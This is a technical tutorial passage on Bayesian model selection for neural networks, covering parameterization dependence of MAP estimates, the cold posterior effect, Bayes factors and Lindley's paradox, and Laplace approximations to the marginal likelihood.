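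A change of coordinates can move the MAP estimate to any value. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues show in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) that one can pick any $\theta_0$, rewrite the model in terms of $(\theta - \theta_0)^3$, and get $\theta_0$ as the MAP estimate whatever the data. Cubing squeezes the points near $\theta_0$ so tightly that the density there becomes infinite. In a milder example, they replaced each weight of a linear model with its reciprocal. The Gaussian prior then no longer favoured small weights, and the fitted curve became less smooth. They doubt that this matters much in practice, since people don't switch coordinates during training and have developed their methods around the standard ones. The standard coordinates therefore work well because of that experience, and Bayes' rule gives no reason to prefer them.

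### Two networks, one function, different penalties

In a ReLU network, different weights can describe the same function. A hidden unit with an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1 contributes $1 \times \max(0, 4x)$ to the output. With weights of 2 and 2, it contributes $2 \times \max(0, 2x)$, which is the same for every $x$. The two settings have the same likelihood but different L2 penalties, because the squared weights add up to 17 in the first case and 8 in the second. With a prior precision of 1, the posterior density at (4, 1) is about 1/90 of the density at (2, 2).

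The MAP estimate therefore always balances the two layers. If the product of the weights is $\beta$, their sum of squares is smallest when both have size $\sqrt{|\beta|}$, where it equals $2|\beta|$. An L2 penalty on a single weight $\beta$ is $\beta^2$, but splitting that weight across two layers changes the penalty to $2|\beta|$, an L1 penalty on the product. The second layer lowers the penalty on a product of 4 from 16 to 8 and raises the penalty on a product of 0.5 from 0.25 to 1. Adding a layer therefore changes which functions the same weight-decay setting favors.

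### Where the probability is

In many dimensions, the peak is also an unusual place for the weights to be. For example, a Gaussian distribution over 100 weights, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has its highest density at the origin, but almost all draws land between 8 and 12 units away, and fewer than one in a trillion land within 5. The density at distance 10 is about $2 \times 10^{16}$ times lower than at distance 5, but a thin shell at distance 10 has about $6 \times 10^{29}$ times the volume of an equally thin shell at distance 5. Probability is density times volume, so the outer shell holds far more probability.

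Kobialka and colleagues analyse a linear network with one input $x$, one output and $M$ hidden units. Its output is $x$ times the sum of $M$ products of two weights. Suppose the data fix that sum at 4. The weights with the highest posterior density then have a squared length of 8 for any $M$. But as $M$ grows, the posterior variance of each weight approaches its prior variance. With 1,000 hidden units and a prior variance of 1, a typical posterior sample has a squared length of about 2,000.

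In that example, predicting from the peak does no harm because the typical sample computes the same function. An atypical peak is a problem for prediction only when typical weights compute a different function. Comparing models by the height of their posterior peaks is unreliable in both cases, as the example of the two invented models showed.

### Looking for the most probable function

If weights are only a means to a function, it seems natural to look for the most probable function instead. Wolpert proposed this in 1993, and Qiu and colleagues developed a more general version. Their objective is

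$$\log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w) - \tfrac12 \log\det \mathcal{J}(w), \qquad \mathcal{J}(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[J_w(x)^\top J_w(x)\right],$$

where $J_w(x)$ contains the derivatives of the network's output at $x$ with respect to every weight. The new term corrects for the stretching seen in the log-odds example. It disfavours weights at which a small change alters the function a lot, because there the same probability is spread over a wider range of functions.

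This makes the answer independent of how the modeller parameterizes the network, but the answer now depends on the input distribution chosen for the expectation. In a regression test on a sum of sine and cosine waves, where the prior and noise level matched the process that generated the data, the new objective gave lower test error than ordinary MAP estimation across a wide range of sample sizes. When Qiu and colleagues averaged over a narrow range of inputs that didn't resemble the test inputs, the method fell short of its best performance. When they assumed ten times too much noise, it underfitted badly, while ordinary MAP estimation stayed fairly stable.

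In neural networks, there is a more basic problem: the density can be infinite. If two hidden units have identical weights, some changes to the weights don't change the function, so the determinant is zero and the density is infinite. Almost every network can reach such a setting, so the "most probable function" is usually degenerate and unrelated to the data. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to the matrix, and then approximate the correction by penalising changes in the output when random noise is added to the weights.

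With this approximation, a network with three hidden layers had lower error than ordinary MAP estimation on seven of eight small regression data sets. The gains on images were slight. For a large network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 96.3% to 96.4%, and calibration error (the gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right) fell from 2.6% to 2.1%. The most probable function is still a single function, and in one of the paper's examples with a narrow prior, it was further from the posterior average than the ordinary MAP solution was.

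### Cold posteriors

If averaging over the posterior is better than using its peak, then sampling the posterior should improve predictions. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported the opposite. They sampled from

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \left(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\right)^{1/T},$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. Lower temperatures sharpen it, and as $T$ approaches 0 all the probability collects at the MAP estimate. A temperature of 0.1 amounts to counting every training example ten times and tightening the prior to match.

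Their main test used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. They ran noisy gradient descent for 1,500 passes through the data and averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks. At $T = 1$ the average did worse than one network trained in the usual way, which reached 92.2% accuracy. Below $T = 0.1$ it improved clearly, and even at $T = 0.0001$ it beat both the ordinary posterior and the single network. A second test, classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, gave the best results at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. This pattern is called the cold posterior effect.

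The headline comparison used different priors for the two methods. The sampled posterior had a prior precision of 1, while the single network used an L2 coefficient of 0.002, which by the conversion $\alpha = N\lambda$ corresponds to a precision of at least 100. But Wenzel and colleagues also ran MAP training and sampling on the same objective with training sets of different sizes. The MAP estimate still performed better when there was plenty of data. With little data, the posterior average held up much better on CIFAR-10 but got worse quickly on the film reviews.

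They then looked for a cause. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior, their sampler agreed with a more exact method, and $T = 1$ was best, as theory requires. Changing the batch size or the prior variance didn't remove the effect, and larger networks needed lower temperatures. They suspected the prior, partly because networks drawn from it tended to assign nearly every image to the same few categories.

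### A more exact sampler

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, repeated the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples by treating the weights as a particle sliding over the posterior surface and computes every step from the full data set. They used 512 of Google's specialised processors. Each posterior sample on CIFAR-10 took 70,248 steps, and the whole run, which kept 720 samples, took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. They left out data augmentation and replaced batch normalisation so that the likelihood was proper.

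| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, $T = 1$ | 89.6% | 70.9% |

Posterior averaging beat the single network by six points, and the ensemble achieved most of that gain. The ensemble chose the same category as the Monte Carlo average on 91.5% of test images, against 85.5% for the single network. But the averaged predictions lost all of their advantage on images with added noise, blur and similar damage, where people often hope Bayesian methods will help. The single network's 83.4% is low because it was trained without augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had reached 92.2% with one network using augmentation and batch normalisation, so on this benchmark a practitioner would do better training on flipped and cropped images than running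 60 million passes of sampling.

Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the cold posterior effect came largely from data augmentation. The effect disappeared when they switched augmentation off in the 2020 code. This fits the counting problem described earlier. Augmented copies carry some extra information, a likelihood that counts each image once leaves it out, and lowering the temperature partly makes up for that. Wenzel and colleagues had tried a clean likelihood in an appendix and judged, with some hesitation, that the effect remained, but Izmailov and colleagues saw near-optimal results at $T = 1$ in the same plot.

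Augmentation can't explain the result on film reviews, because the likelihood in the 2020 experiment was already free of its effects. Izmailov and colleagues found that $T = 1$ beat every other temperature they tried on the film reviews. But they had changed both the sampler and the prior variance (1/40 instead of 1), so the result doesn't show which change mattered. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) suggests that cooling helps by correcting for common priors, which imply far more random error in the labels than carefully labelled benchmarks contain.

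### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies suggest that the cold posterior effect often comes from the approximation to the posterior. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven practical approximations under four families of priors, on three image data sets without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. The choice of approximation mattered much more than the prior family, which made little difference. Variational methods that fit a separate Gaussian to each weight showed a strong cold posterior effect and were the least accurate even at their best temperatures. Methods that train a group of networks while pushing them apart depended much less on temperature, and often matched or beat the MAP baseline, which was ordinary training with weight decay. So the effect can appear without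 augmentation when the approximation is crude. Because none of the seven methods is exact, the study can't show how the true posterior would behave.

The effect also appears outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports it in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards to choose actions. On a set of simplified Atari games, scores were higher at lower temperatures.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tests averaging over weights in networks trained in advance to make predictions for new tables of data. Ensembles beat their average member at every network size. A variational method, which averages around a single peak, beat the network at the centre of that peak by 0.2% to 2.5%, with smaller gains for larger networks. On tables with 1,000 rows, an ensemble of networks of one size roughly matched a single network of the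 next size up. The best choice of network size can therefore depend on whether the candidates are single networks or averages.

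## The marginal likelihood and the Bayes factor

Posterior averaging gives one architecture's predictions after the data have narrowed down its weights. Comparing two architectures by Bayes' rule instead requires averaging each one's likelihood over its prior on the weights.

### Definitions, and how to read the size of a Bayes factor

The marginal likelihood, the integral that normalises the posterior, is a model's likelihood averaged over its prior. In other words, it is the average probability that an untrained network gives to the observed outputs, taken over infinitely many random draws of its weights from the prior. Calculating it requires every constant in the likelihood and the prior, including those that have no effect on training.

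The Bayes factor for model 1 against model 0 is the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, and it converts prior odds into posterior odds:

$$\frac{p(M_1 \mid D)}{p(M_0 \mid D)} = B_{10} \times \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_0)}, \qquad B_{10} = \frac{p(D \mid M_1)}{p(D \mid M_0)} .$$

For the two invented one-weight models, the Bayes factor was 1.4 in favour of the model with the worse best fit. Someone who had thought the other model three times as plausible now has odds of about 0.47 to 1 for the model with the worse best fit, and so still prefers the other. The Bayes factor doesn't depend on the prior odds, so researchers can report it without agreeing on them.

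Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, suggest the following reading, adapted from an older scale by Jeffreys.

| Bayes factor | Evidence for the favoured model |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Barely worth mentioning |
| 3 to 20 | Positive |
| 20 to 150 | Strong |
| Over 150 | Very strong |

They offer these labels as rough guidelines and mention an argument that a criminal conviction on forensic evidence alone should require odds of at least 1,000. The labels are of little use for large data sets. If one network's log-probability for the correct label is higher than another's by an average of 0.01 over 50,000 images, the logarithm of the Bayes factor is 500, far above the top of the scale.

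MacKay uses E. T. Jaynes's "Sure Thing" hypothesis to show another reason prior odds matter. This hypothesis predicts exactly the data set that occurred, so no model can have a higher marginal likelihood. But there is one such hypothesis for every possible data set, and they must share the prior probability, so each gets almost none. Ranking models by marginal likelihood alone is safe only if nobody built a candidate to match the data.

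### Why flexible models pay a price

A model assigns a probability to every possible data set before the outputs are observed, and those probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are three inputs and each output is yes or no, which makes eight possible data sets. A rigid model can produce only "all yes" and "all no", with probability 1/2 each. A flexible model can produce all eight, with probability 1/8 each. If the outputs are all yes, the Bayes factor is 4 in favour of the rigid model, although both models can fit the data perfectly. If the outputs are yes, no, yes, the rigid model has a marginal likelihood of zero, so the Bayes factor favours the flexible model.

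This is the Bayesian version of Occam's razor, the principle that one shouldn't prefer a needlessly complex explanation, and it requires no separate penalty for complexity. MacKay drew it schematically as two curves, one tall and narrow and the other low and wide. Murray and Ghahramani (2005) later computed actual curves for a toy problem in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*.

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, give a historical example. In the early twentieth century, astronomers could explain the irregularities in Mercury's orbit with an undiscovered planet, orbital debris, a change to Newton's law of gravity or general relativity. The first three could have accommodated many other orbits, but general relativity could not, and William Jefferys and James Berger calculated in 1991 that it had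 a much higher marginal likelihood.

Complexity in this sense means how widely a model spreads its predictions, not how many weights it has. A network with a million weights can still have a high marginal likelihood if its prior concentrates on functions that resemble the data.

### Ten observations

In a problem with a single unknown, the integral has an exact answer. Suppose ten observations have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and their average is 0.8. Model 0 fixes the true mean at 0. Model 1 leaves it unknown and gives it a Gaussian prior centred on 0, with standard deviation $\tau$.

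The average contains everything the data can reveal about the mean. Under model 0 it has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/10. Under model 1 the uncertainty about the mean adds to this, and the variance becomes $\tau^2 + 1/10$. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two densities at 0.8:

$$B_{10} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+10\tau^2}}\,\exp\left(\frac{32\,\tau^2}{1+10\tau^2}\right).$$

For $\tau = 1$ the densities are 0.284 and 0.051, a ratio of 5.5. The MAP estimate of the mean is $8\tau^2/(1+10\tau^2)$, which is the observed average pulled slightly towards zero.

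| $\tau$ | MAP estimate | Likelihood at MAP, relative to model 0 | Occam factor | Bayes factor for model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 23.9 | 0.231 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 24.5 | 0.0315 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 24.5 | 0.00316 | 0.08 |

Increasing $\tau$ from 10 to 100 changes the MAP estimate by less than 0.001 but divides the Bayes factor by ten. Across the whole table, the Bayes factor shifts from positive evidence for model 1 to positive evidence for model 0, a reversal that neither the estimates nor their fit would reveal.

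The change comes from the Occam factor. MacKay writes the marginal likelihood as the likelihood at the best-fitting parameters times this factor, roughly the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. The product is exact here because the posterior is Gaussian. For $\tau = 100$ the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.316, and 0.316/100 gives the value in the table. For $\tau = 1$ the ratio of widths is 0.30, and the factor is somewhat lower because the estimate lies some way from the centre of the prior. MacKay suggests thinking of a model as a collection of submodels, of which only one survives when the data arrive, or about one in 316 for $\tau = 100$.

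The Bayes factor is highest at $\tau \approx 0.73$, where it reaches 5.9, so no Gaussian prior centred on zero can give more than "positive" evidence for model 1. Even a prior that puts all its probability on exactly 0.8, which nobody could justify without seeing the data, gives only 24.5.

### Two ways to take the marginal likelihood apart

Bayes' rule can be rearranged to read $p(D) = p(D \mid w)\,p(w)/p(w \mid D)$, which holds at every setting of the weights. Take logarithms and average both sides over the posterior. The left side doesn't depend on $w$, so averaging leaves it alone:

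$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right]}_{\text{average fit}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\left[\log \frac{p(w \mid D)}{p(w)}\right]}_{\text{KL divergence}} .$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from prior to posterior. It measures how much the data changed the distribution over the parameters, and it is zero if they didn't change it. In the example, the average fit of model 1, relative to model 0, is 2.72 for $\tau = 1$ and 2.70 for the two wider priors. The KL divergence is 1.01, 2.96 and 5.26, from the narrowest prior to the widest. For $\tau = 100$, the average fit minus the KL divergence is −2.56, and $e^{-2.56}$ is the Bayes factor of 0.08. A training run gives the log-likelihood at one setting of the weights, which is often a reasonable approximation to the average fit. It gives no estimate of the KL divergence,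 which depends on the width of the posterior.

Another decomposition treats the data as a sequence. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$p(D) = p(t_1)\; p(t_2 \mid t_1)\; p(t_3 \mid t_1, t_2) \cdots p(t_N \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{N-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability that the model gives to the next data point, averaged over the posterior given the earlier points. The log marginal likelihood is the sum of the logs of these probabilities, so it measures how well the model predicts each new point in turn. Kass and Raftery value this interpretation because it gives the Bayes factor a meaning even when none of the models is true.

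Suppose the first of the ten observations happened to be 0.8. The Bayes factor from that observation alone is 0.83 for $\tau = 1$, 0.14 for $\tau = 10$ and 0.014 for $\tau = 100$. The other nine observations contribute 6.7, 5.7 and 5.6. After a single data point the three versions of model 1 predict almost equally well, and they all beat model 0. Nearly all the disagreement comes from the first prediction, when the model had only its prior to go on. (Leaving out such early factors gives the conditional marginal likelihood, which Lotfi and colleagues recommend for choosing between trained models.)

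### Lindley's paradox

A conventional significance test on the same ten observations rejects model 0. The average is 2.53 standard errors from zero, and if the true mean were zero, 1.1% of samples would have an average at least that far from zero. A Bayesian who sets $\tau = 100$ concludes from the same data that a mean of zero is about 13 times as probable as the alternative.

Dennis Lindley described this conflict in 1957 as "a statistical paradox". Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys–Lindley's paradox*, gives an example with 16,818 observations whose average is 1.96 standard errors from zero, a prior on the mean with the same standard deviation as the noise, and equal prior odds. The test rejects a mean of zero at the 5% level, but the posterior probability that the mean is zero is 95%.

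The two cases have the same cause. If the average stays 2.53 standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor depends on the sample size $n$ and the prior width only through the product $n\tau^2$. With $\tau = 1$, a sample of 1,000 gives 0.77 and a sample of 100,000 gives 0.08, the same values that wider priors produced with ten observations. With 100,000 observations, the average is only 0.008. The prior with $\tau = 1$ puts very little probability on means that close to zero, so the average is easier to explain as noise around a true mean of zero.

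Lindley acknowledged that Jeffreys had noticed the effect first. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, trace it to a 1935 paper and argue that Jeffreys considered it a strength. Jeffreys thought a fixed number of standard errors couldn't sensibly measure evidence at every sample size. Kass and Raftery give a practical example from sociology, a study of 113,556 cases in which a standard significance test rejected a model that explained 99.7% of the deviance, while the Bayes factor favored it.

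Wagenmakers and Ly also show that the paradox arises whenever one model's prior is more concentrated around zero than the other's, even if neither model fixes a parameter at exactly zero. This is the case for two networks with different prior precisions. Robert points out, though, that with real data the number of standard errors doesn't stay constant as the sample grows. If the true mean differs from zero, that number keeps rising, and both methods end up rejecting model 0.

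With enough data, the prior's width has little effect on an estimate, but it still affects the marginal likelihood, which contains the prior density near the estimate as a factor however large the sample is. With several parameters, these factors multiply. In Bishop's network of 13 weights, making the prior ten times as wide for every weight would divide the marginal likelihood by about $10^{13}$ if the data determined all 13 weights well. Widening the prior on a weight that the data leave undetermined does not lower the marginal likelihood, because the weight's posterior widens too.

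### Why an improper prior leaves the Bayes factor undefined

Giving every possible mean the same prior density $c$ avoids choosing $\tau$, but it makes the Bayes factor depend on $c$, which has no correct value. Training without a penalty implies this improper prior. The MAP estimate is 0.80 for any $c$, but the Bayes factor for model 1 is $19.4\,c$. With $c = 1$ this is nearly strong evidence for model 1, and with $c = 0.01$ it is 5 to 1 against it.

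The constant in an improper prior cancels if both models share the parameter, and Jeffreys used an improper prior for an unknown noise level on that basis. It doesn't cancel for networks of different sizes. If one has $d_1$ weights and the other $d_0$, a constant density $c$ on each weight leaves a factor of $c^{\,d_1 - d_0}$ in the Bayes factor. Kass and Raftery describe one remedy, which is to use part of the data to turn the improper prior into a proper one and compute the Bayes factor from the rest. In the ten-observation example, using the first observation this way gives a Bayes factor of 5.6 from the other nine.

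### What it takes to choose an architecture this way

The 2015 claim that Bayesian model selection can settle a network's design relies on four premises: each architecture has a prior that expresses a real belief, the priors are comparable across sizes, at least one candidate is a good model of the data, and the marginal likelihood is computable. If all four hold, and the candidates were equally plausible beforehand, then the architecture with the highest marginal likelihood is the most probable one. Reading a training run as MAP estimation supplies the mathematical form of a prior, because the penalty corresponds to one, but it doesn't establish any of the four premises.

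Most practitioners choose a penalty strength because it trains well, not because it expresses their beliefs about the weights. But the prior is part of the model, so a low marginal likelihood for a five-layer network applies only to five layers with that particular prior. MacKay recommends trying many priors instead of searching for the one right prior, and comparing them by marginal likelihood as separate hypotheses. Kass and Raftery recommend reporting how much the Bayes factor changes with the prior. In one of their examples, two models of the mistakes people make when writing database queries had 15 prior settings between them, some based on guesswork. They approximated the Bayes factor under about ten million alternative priors. The original value was about 8, and the lowest value under any prior they thought reasonable was 3, so they concluded that there was some evidence for the favoured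 model, but not strong evidence.

Using the same prior precision for every architecture does not make their priors comparable. A network's output is a weighted sum over the units in its last hidden layer. With a fixed prior variance for each weight, the prior variance of the sum grows in proportion to the number of units. Going from 100 units to 1,000 therefore multiplies the prior standard deviation of the output by about 3.2. In the ten-observation example, widening the prior from $\tau = 1$ to $\tau = 3.2$ lowers the Bayes factor from 5.5 to 2.4. Comparing networks of different widths at the same prior precision therefore partly compares assumptions about how large the outputs should be. Dividing the prior variance of the outgoing weights by the number of units removes this problem. Depth has no equally simple correction, because extra layers also change the shape of the prior on the units.

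Because the Bayes factor is a ratio, a poor model can win by a huge margin over a worse one, so the comparison needs a good candidate. Kass and Raftery share the worry that people take such a winner too seriously. MacKay's answer is that modellers can always add candidates. When the best model predicts badly, they invent a new one and compute its marginal likelihood on the same data.

The integral has a closed form in the example because the unknown mean enters linearly and every distribution is Gaussian. The same is true of linear regression with Gaussian priors, but not of networks with hidden layers. Averaging the likelihood over random draws from the prior can in principle estimate the integral, but Kass and Raftery note that when the posterior is much narrower than the prior, nearly all the draws have tiny likelihoods and a few with high likelihoods dominate the average.

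Scientists who work with computer simulations have the same problem, and some now use neural networks to get around it. Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, simulate many data sets from an epidemic model and train a network to learn how probable each one is, then use the network to estimate the marginal likelihood for the real data. Gloeckler, Manzano-Patrón and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control*, train a network to output probabilities for the models directly, without estimating the marginal likelihood. Neither method transfers easily to choosing an image classifier. Chatha and colleagues' estimator assumes continuous data and may struggle when the data have very many dimensions, whereas a classifier's data set is a list of tens of thousands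 of discrete labels.

### Gelman's objection and the case for prior dependence

The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to using Occam's razor to pick models. In the blog post *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), he quotes Radford Neal's view that deliberately limiting a model's complexity isn't fruitful when the problem is complex. If a simple model does better than a complex one, Neal would look for a different complex model that captures whatever made the simple one succeed. Gelman particularly dislikes calculations that conclude, say, that a coefficient has a 60% probability of being exactly zero. He would keep the coefficient and shrink it towards zero.

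MacKay replied that he had no objection to very large models, and that Occam's razor applies within them too. His example was a model with infinitely many parameters and one setting that controls how wiggly its functions are. The wiggliest functions fit the data best, but the posterior usually favours a less wiggly setting. Gelman accepted that example but still worried that people would use the razor as an excuse for simple models. For neural networks, this position favours keeping one large network and adjusting the strength of its prior over comparing networks of different widths.

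Other critics focus on the priors. In the example, the models with $\tau = 10$ and $\tau = 100$ make nearly identical predictions for an eleventh observation, but their Bayes factors differ by a factor of ten. It seems wrong for a choice with almost no effect on predictions to decide which model is selected.

Lotfi and colleagues reply that this is not a defect, because the marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the prior. With $\tau = 100$, a mean of 80 is unremarkable under the prior, so the model did predict an average of 0.8 badly. Robert makes a similar point about increasingly vague priors, arguing that someone who is completely undecided about what the alternative predicts has no good reason to choose it.

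The defence is correct about what the quantity means, but it helps only people who chose their prior to express a belief. If someone set $\tau = 100$ to avoid thinking about the question, the Bayes factor tests a claim that nobody made, and most priors in deep learning are of this kind. Lotfi and colleagues add that the marginal likelihood is better suited to testing fixed hypotheses than to choosing a model to train. The astronomers wanted to know whether general relativity, as it stood before the Mercury data, was right, whereas someone choosing a network does not care how well it would have predicted before training.

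### Choosing one model or averaging over several

Bayes' rule gives a probability for every candidate, and nothing in it says to keep only the most probable one. Model averaging uses them all:

$$p(t \mid x, D) = \sum_k p(t \mid x, D, M_k)\; p(M_k \mid D).$$

Each term averages over the weights of one architecture, and the sum averages over architectures. Kass and Raftery report that averaging over models predicted held-out cases better than any single model on several data sets, and that the gain was larger than the differences between the good single models.

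One of their examples compares two link functions, in the original statistical sense of the term. The data cover 441 Irish pupils and record who completed secondary education. For able pupils from well-off families, the best estimate was that attending an academic school rather than a vocational one multiplied the odds of finishing by 23 under the log-odds link and by 91 under the complementary log-log link. The Bayes factor favoured the complementary log-log link by only 3.7. This value hardly changed across the priors they tried, perhaps because both models used the same predictors. With equal prior odds, the complementary log-log model has a posterior probability of 79%.

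| Model | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds link | 23 | 10 to 52 |
| Complementary log-log link | 94 | 24 to 338 |
| Average of both | 77 | 13 to 314 |

Using only the more probable link would have given an interval that starts at 24. That is above the median under the other link, which still had about a one in five chance of being right. Kass and Raftery consider it acceptable to use a single model when its probability is close to one, or when all the leading models give similar answers.

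With 50,000 training images, the posterior probability of the top model is nearly always close to one. If two networks differ by only 0.01 per image in log-probability, the Bayes factor is $e^{500}$ and the better network gets almost all the weight, so averaging over architectures in practice selects one of them. An error of 1% in an estimated log marginal likelihood of −10,000 changes the Bayes factor by a factor of $e^{100}$. That would not reverse a comparison with a Bayes factor of $e^{500}$, but it could reverse any comparison in which the two log marginal likelihoods differ by less than 100.

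## Estimating the marginal likelihood from the MAP solution: Laplace's method

Random draws from the prior almost never fit the data, so Laplace's method starts from weights that do. It approximates the unnormalised posterior as a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate, then estimates the marginal likelihood as the volume under that Gaussian, computed from its height and curvature. The approximation dates from the eighteenth century, and MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992.

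### From a peak to an integral

Call the log-likelihood plus the log-prior the log-joint, $\log p(D, w \mid M)$. Training maximises it, and the marginal likelihood is the integral of its exponential over all the weights. Near the MAP estimate $\hat w$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\log p(D, w \mid M) \approx \log p(D, \hat w \mid M) - \tfrac12 (w - \hat w)^\top H (w - \hat w), \qquad H = -\nabla^2 \log p(D, w \mid M)\big|_{\hat w} .$$

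The expansion has no first-order term because the slope is zero at a peak. $H$ is the Hessian of the training objective, once that objective is scaled to be the negative log-joint. (*Laplace Redux* and Lotfi and colleagues each print a sign error in their formulas for this matrix. The prior precision adds to the curvature of the loss.)

Exponentiating the right-hand side gives a constant times a Gaussian bump. Along each eigenvector of $H$, the bump is an ordinary bell curve with area $\sqrt{2\pi/h_i}$, where $h_i$ is the eigenvalue. With $d$ weights, the areas multiply to $(2\pi)^{d/2}(\det H)^{-1/2}$, so

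$$\log p(D \mid M) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat w, M) + \log p(\hat w \mid M) + \frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac12 \log\det H .$$

A training run gives the first two terms, once the constants that training ignores are added back. The third term is trivial to compute. The last term does not come from training, and computing it requires the curvature in every direction.

With a Gaussian prior of precision $\alpha$, the estimate is easier to interpret. The Hessian is then $G + \alpha I$, where $G$ is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood. The factors of $2\pi$ cancel against those in the prior, leaving

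$$\log p(D \mid M) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat w, M) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert \hat w\rVert^2 - \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(1 + \frac{g_i}{\alpha}\right),$$

with $g_i$ the eigenvalues of $G$. *Flatness After All?* (2025) derives this form for more general Gaussian priors. The last two terms together are the logarithm of the Occam factor. A direction that the data leave undetermined has $g_i = 0$ and costs nothing. A direction with a hundred times the prior's curvature costs 2.3, because the data have shrunk the range of plausible values to about a tenth of its original width.

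In the ten-observation example with $\tau = 1$, the data contribute curvature 10 and the prior contributes 1. The log-likelihood at the MAP estimate is 3.17 relative to model 0. Subtracting 0.26 for the size of the estimate and $\frac12\log 11 = 1.20$ for the curvature leaves 1.71, and $e^{1.71}$ is the Bayes factor of 5.5 found earlier. Laplace's method is exact here because the log-joint of a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior is quadratic. The approximation gets worse for skewed, heavy-tailed or many-peaked posteriors, as *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026) notes.

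Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima, where the loss rises slowly in every direction, generalise better than sharp ones. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, point out that the log-determinant also favours flat minima. But it measures flatness relative to the prior. Flatness alone depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. For example, the ReLU unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 4 and 1 computes the same function as one with weights of 2 and 2. If the data fix the product at 4, the loss is about twice as sharply curved at the first setting as at the second (17 against 8, in the same units).

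### The cost of the Hessian

The Hessian has $d^2$ entries, and computing its determinant takes on the order of $d^3$ operations. For ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, the matrix would take up about two petabytes. In *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) limited their exact experiments to networks of at most 46,000 weights, the largest whose Hessian they could handle on one A100 graphics processor.

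Size isn't the only difficulty. Away from a true minimum, the exact Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, and then the Gaussian integral diverges. Nearly all practical methods therefore start by replacing it with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN). By the chain rule, the second derivative of the loss has two parts. One comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, and the other from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights. The GGN keeps only the part from the loss:

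$$H \approx J^\top L\, J + \alpha I .$$

For $N$ examples and $C$ outputs, the Jacobian $J$ is the $NC \times d$ matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every weight. $L$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, in one $C \times C$ block per example. For standard losses, $J^\top L J$ has no negative eigenvalues. The approximation is exact when the outputs are linear in the weights, as they are for the last layer's weights. For a whole network, it amounts to replacing the network with its tangent at $\hat w$. Building $J^\top L J$ still takes on the order of $d^2NC$ operations.

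The empirical Fisher matrix is cheaper, because it uses only the gradient of the loss on each example:

$$H \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla \ell_n \nabla \ell_n^\top + \alpha I .$$

This saves a factor of about $C$, but the empirical Fisher can make the curvature penalty far too small for a network that fits its training set almost perfectly. If a two-category classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the true curvature with respect to its single output is $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, whereas the squared gradient is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, which is 99 times smaller. Averaging the squared gradient over labels drawn from the network's own probabilities, instead of using the observed label, recovers 0.0099. That average is the ordinary Fisher matrix, which equals the GGN for the usual losses.

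When there are fewer examples than weights, an identity for determinants helps. Immer and colleagues use it to exchange the $d \times d$ matrix for one whose size depends on the data. It can be written as

$$\det\left(J^\top L J + \alpha I_d\right) = \alpha^{d}\, \det\left(I_{NC} + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, L J J^\top\right).$$

Their version uses the inverse of $L$, which doesn't exist for ordinary cross-entropy because adding the same number to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged. The matrix on the right has $NC$ rows, while the same trick for the empirical Fisher gives a matrix with only $N$ rows. Immer and colleagues use full determinants on small tabular datasets, where this takes little compute.

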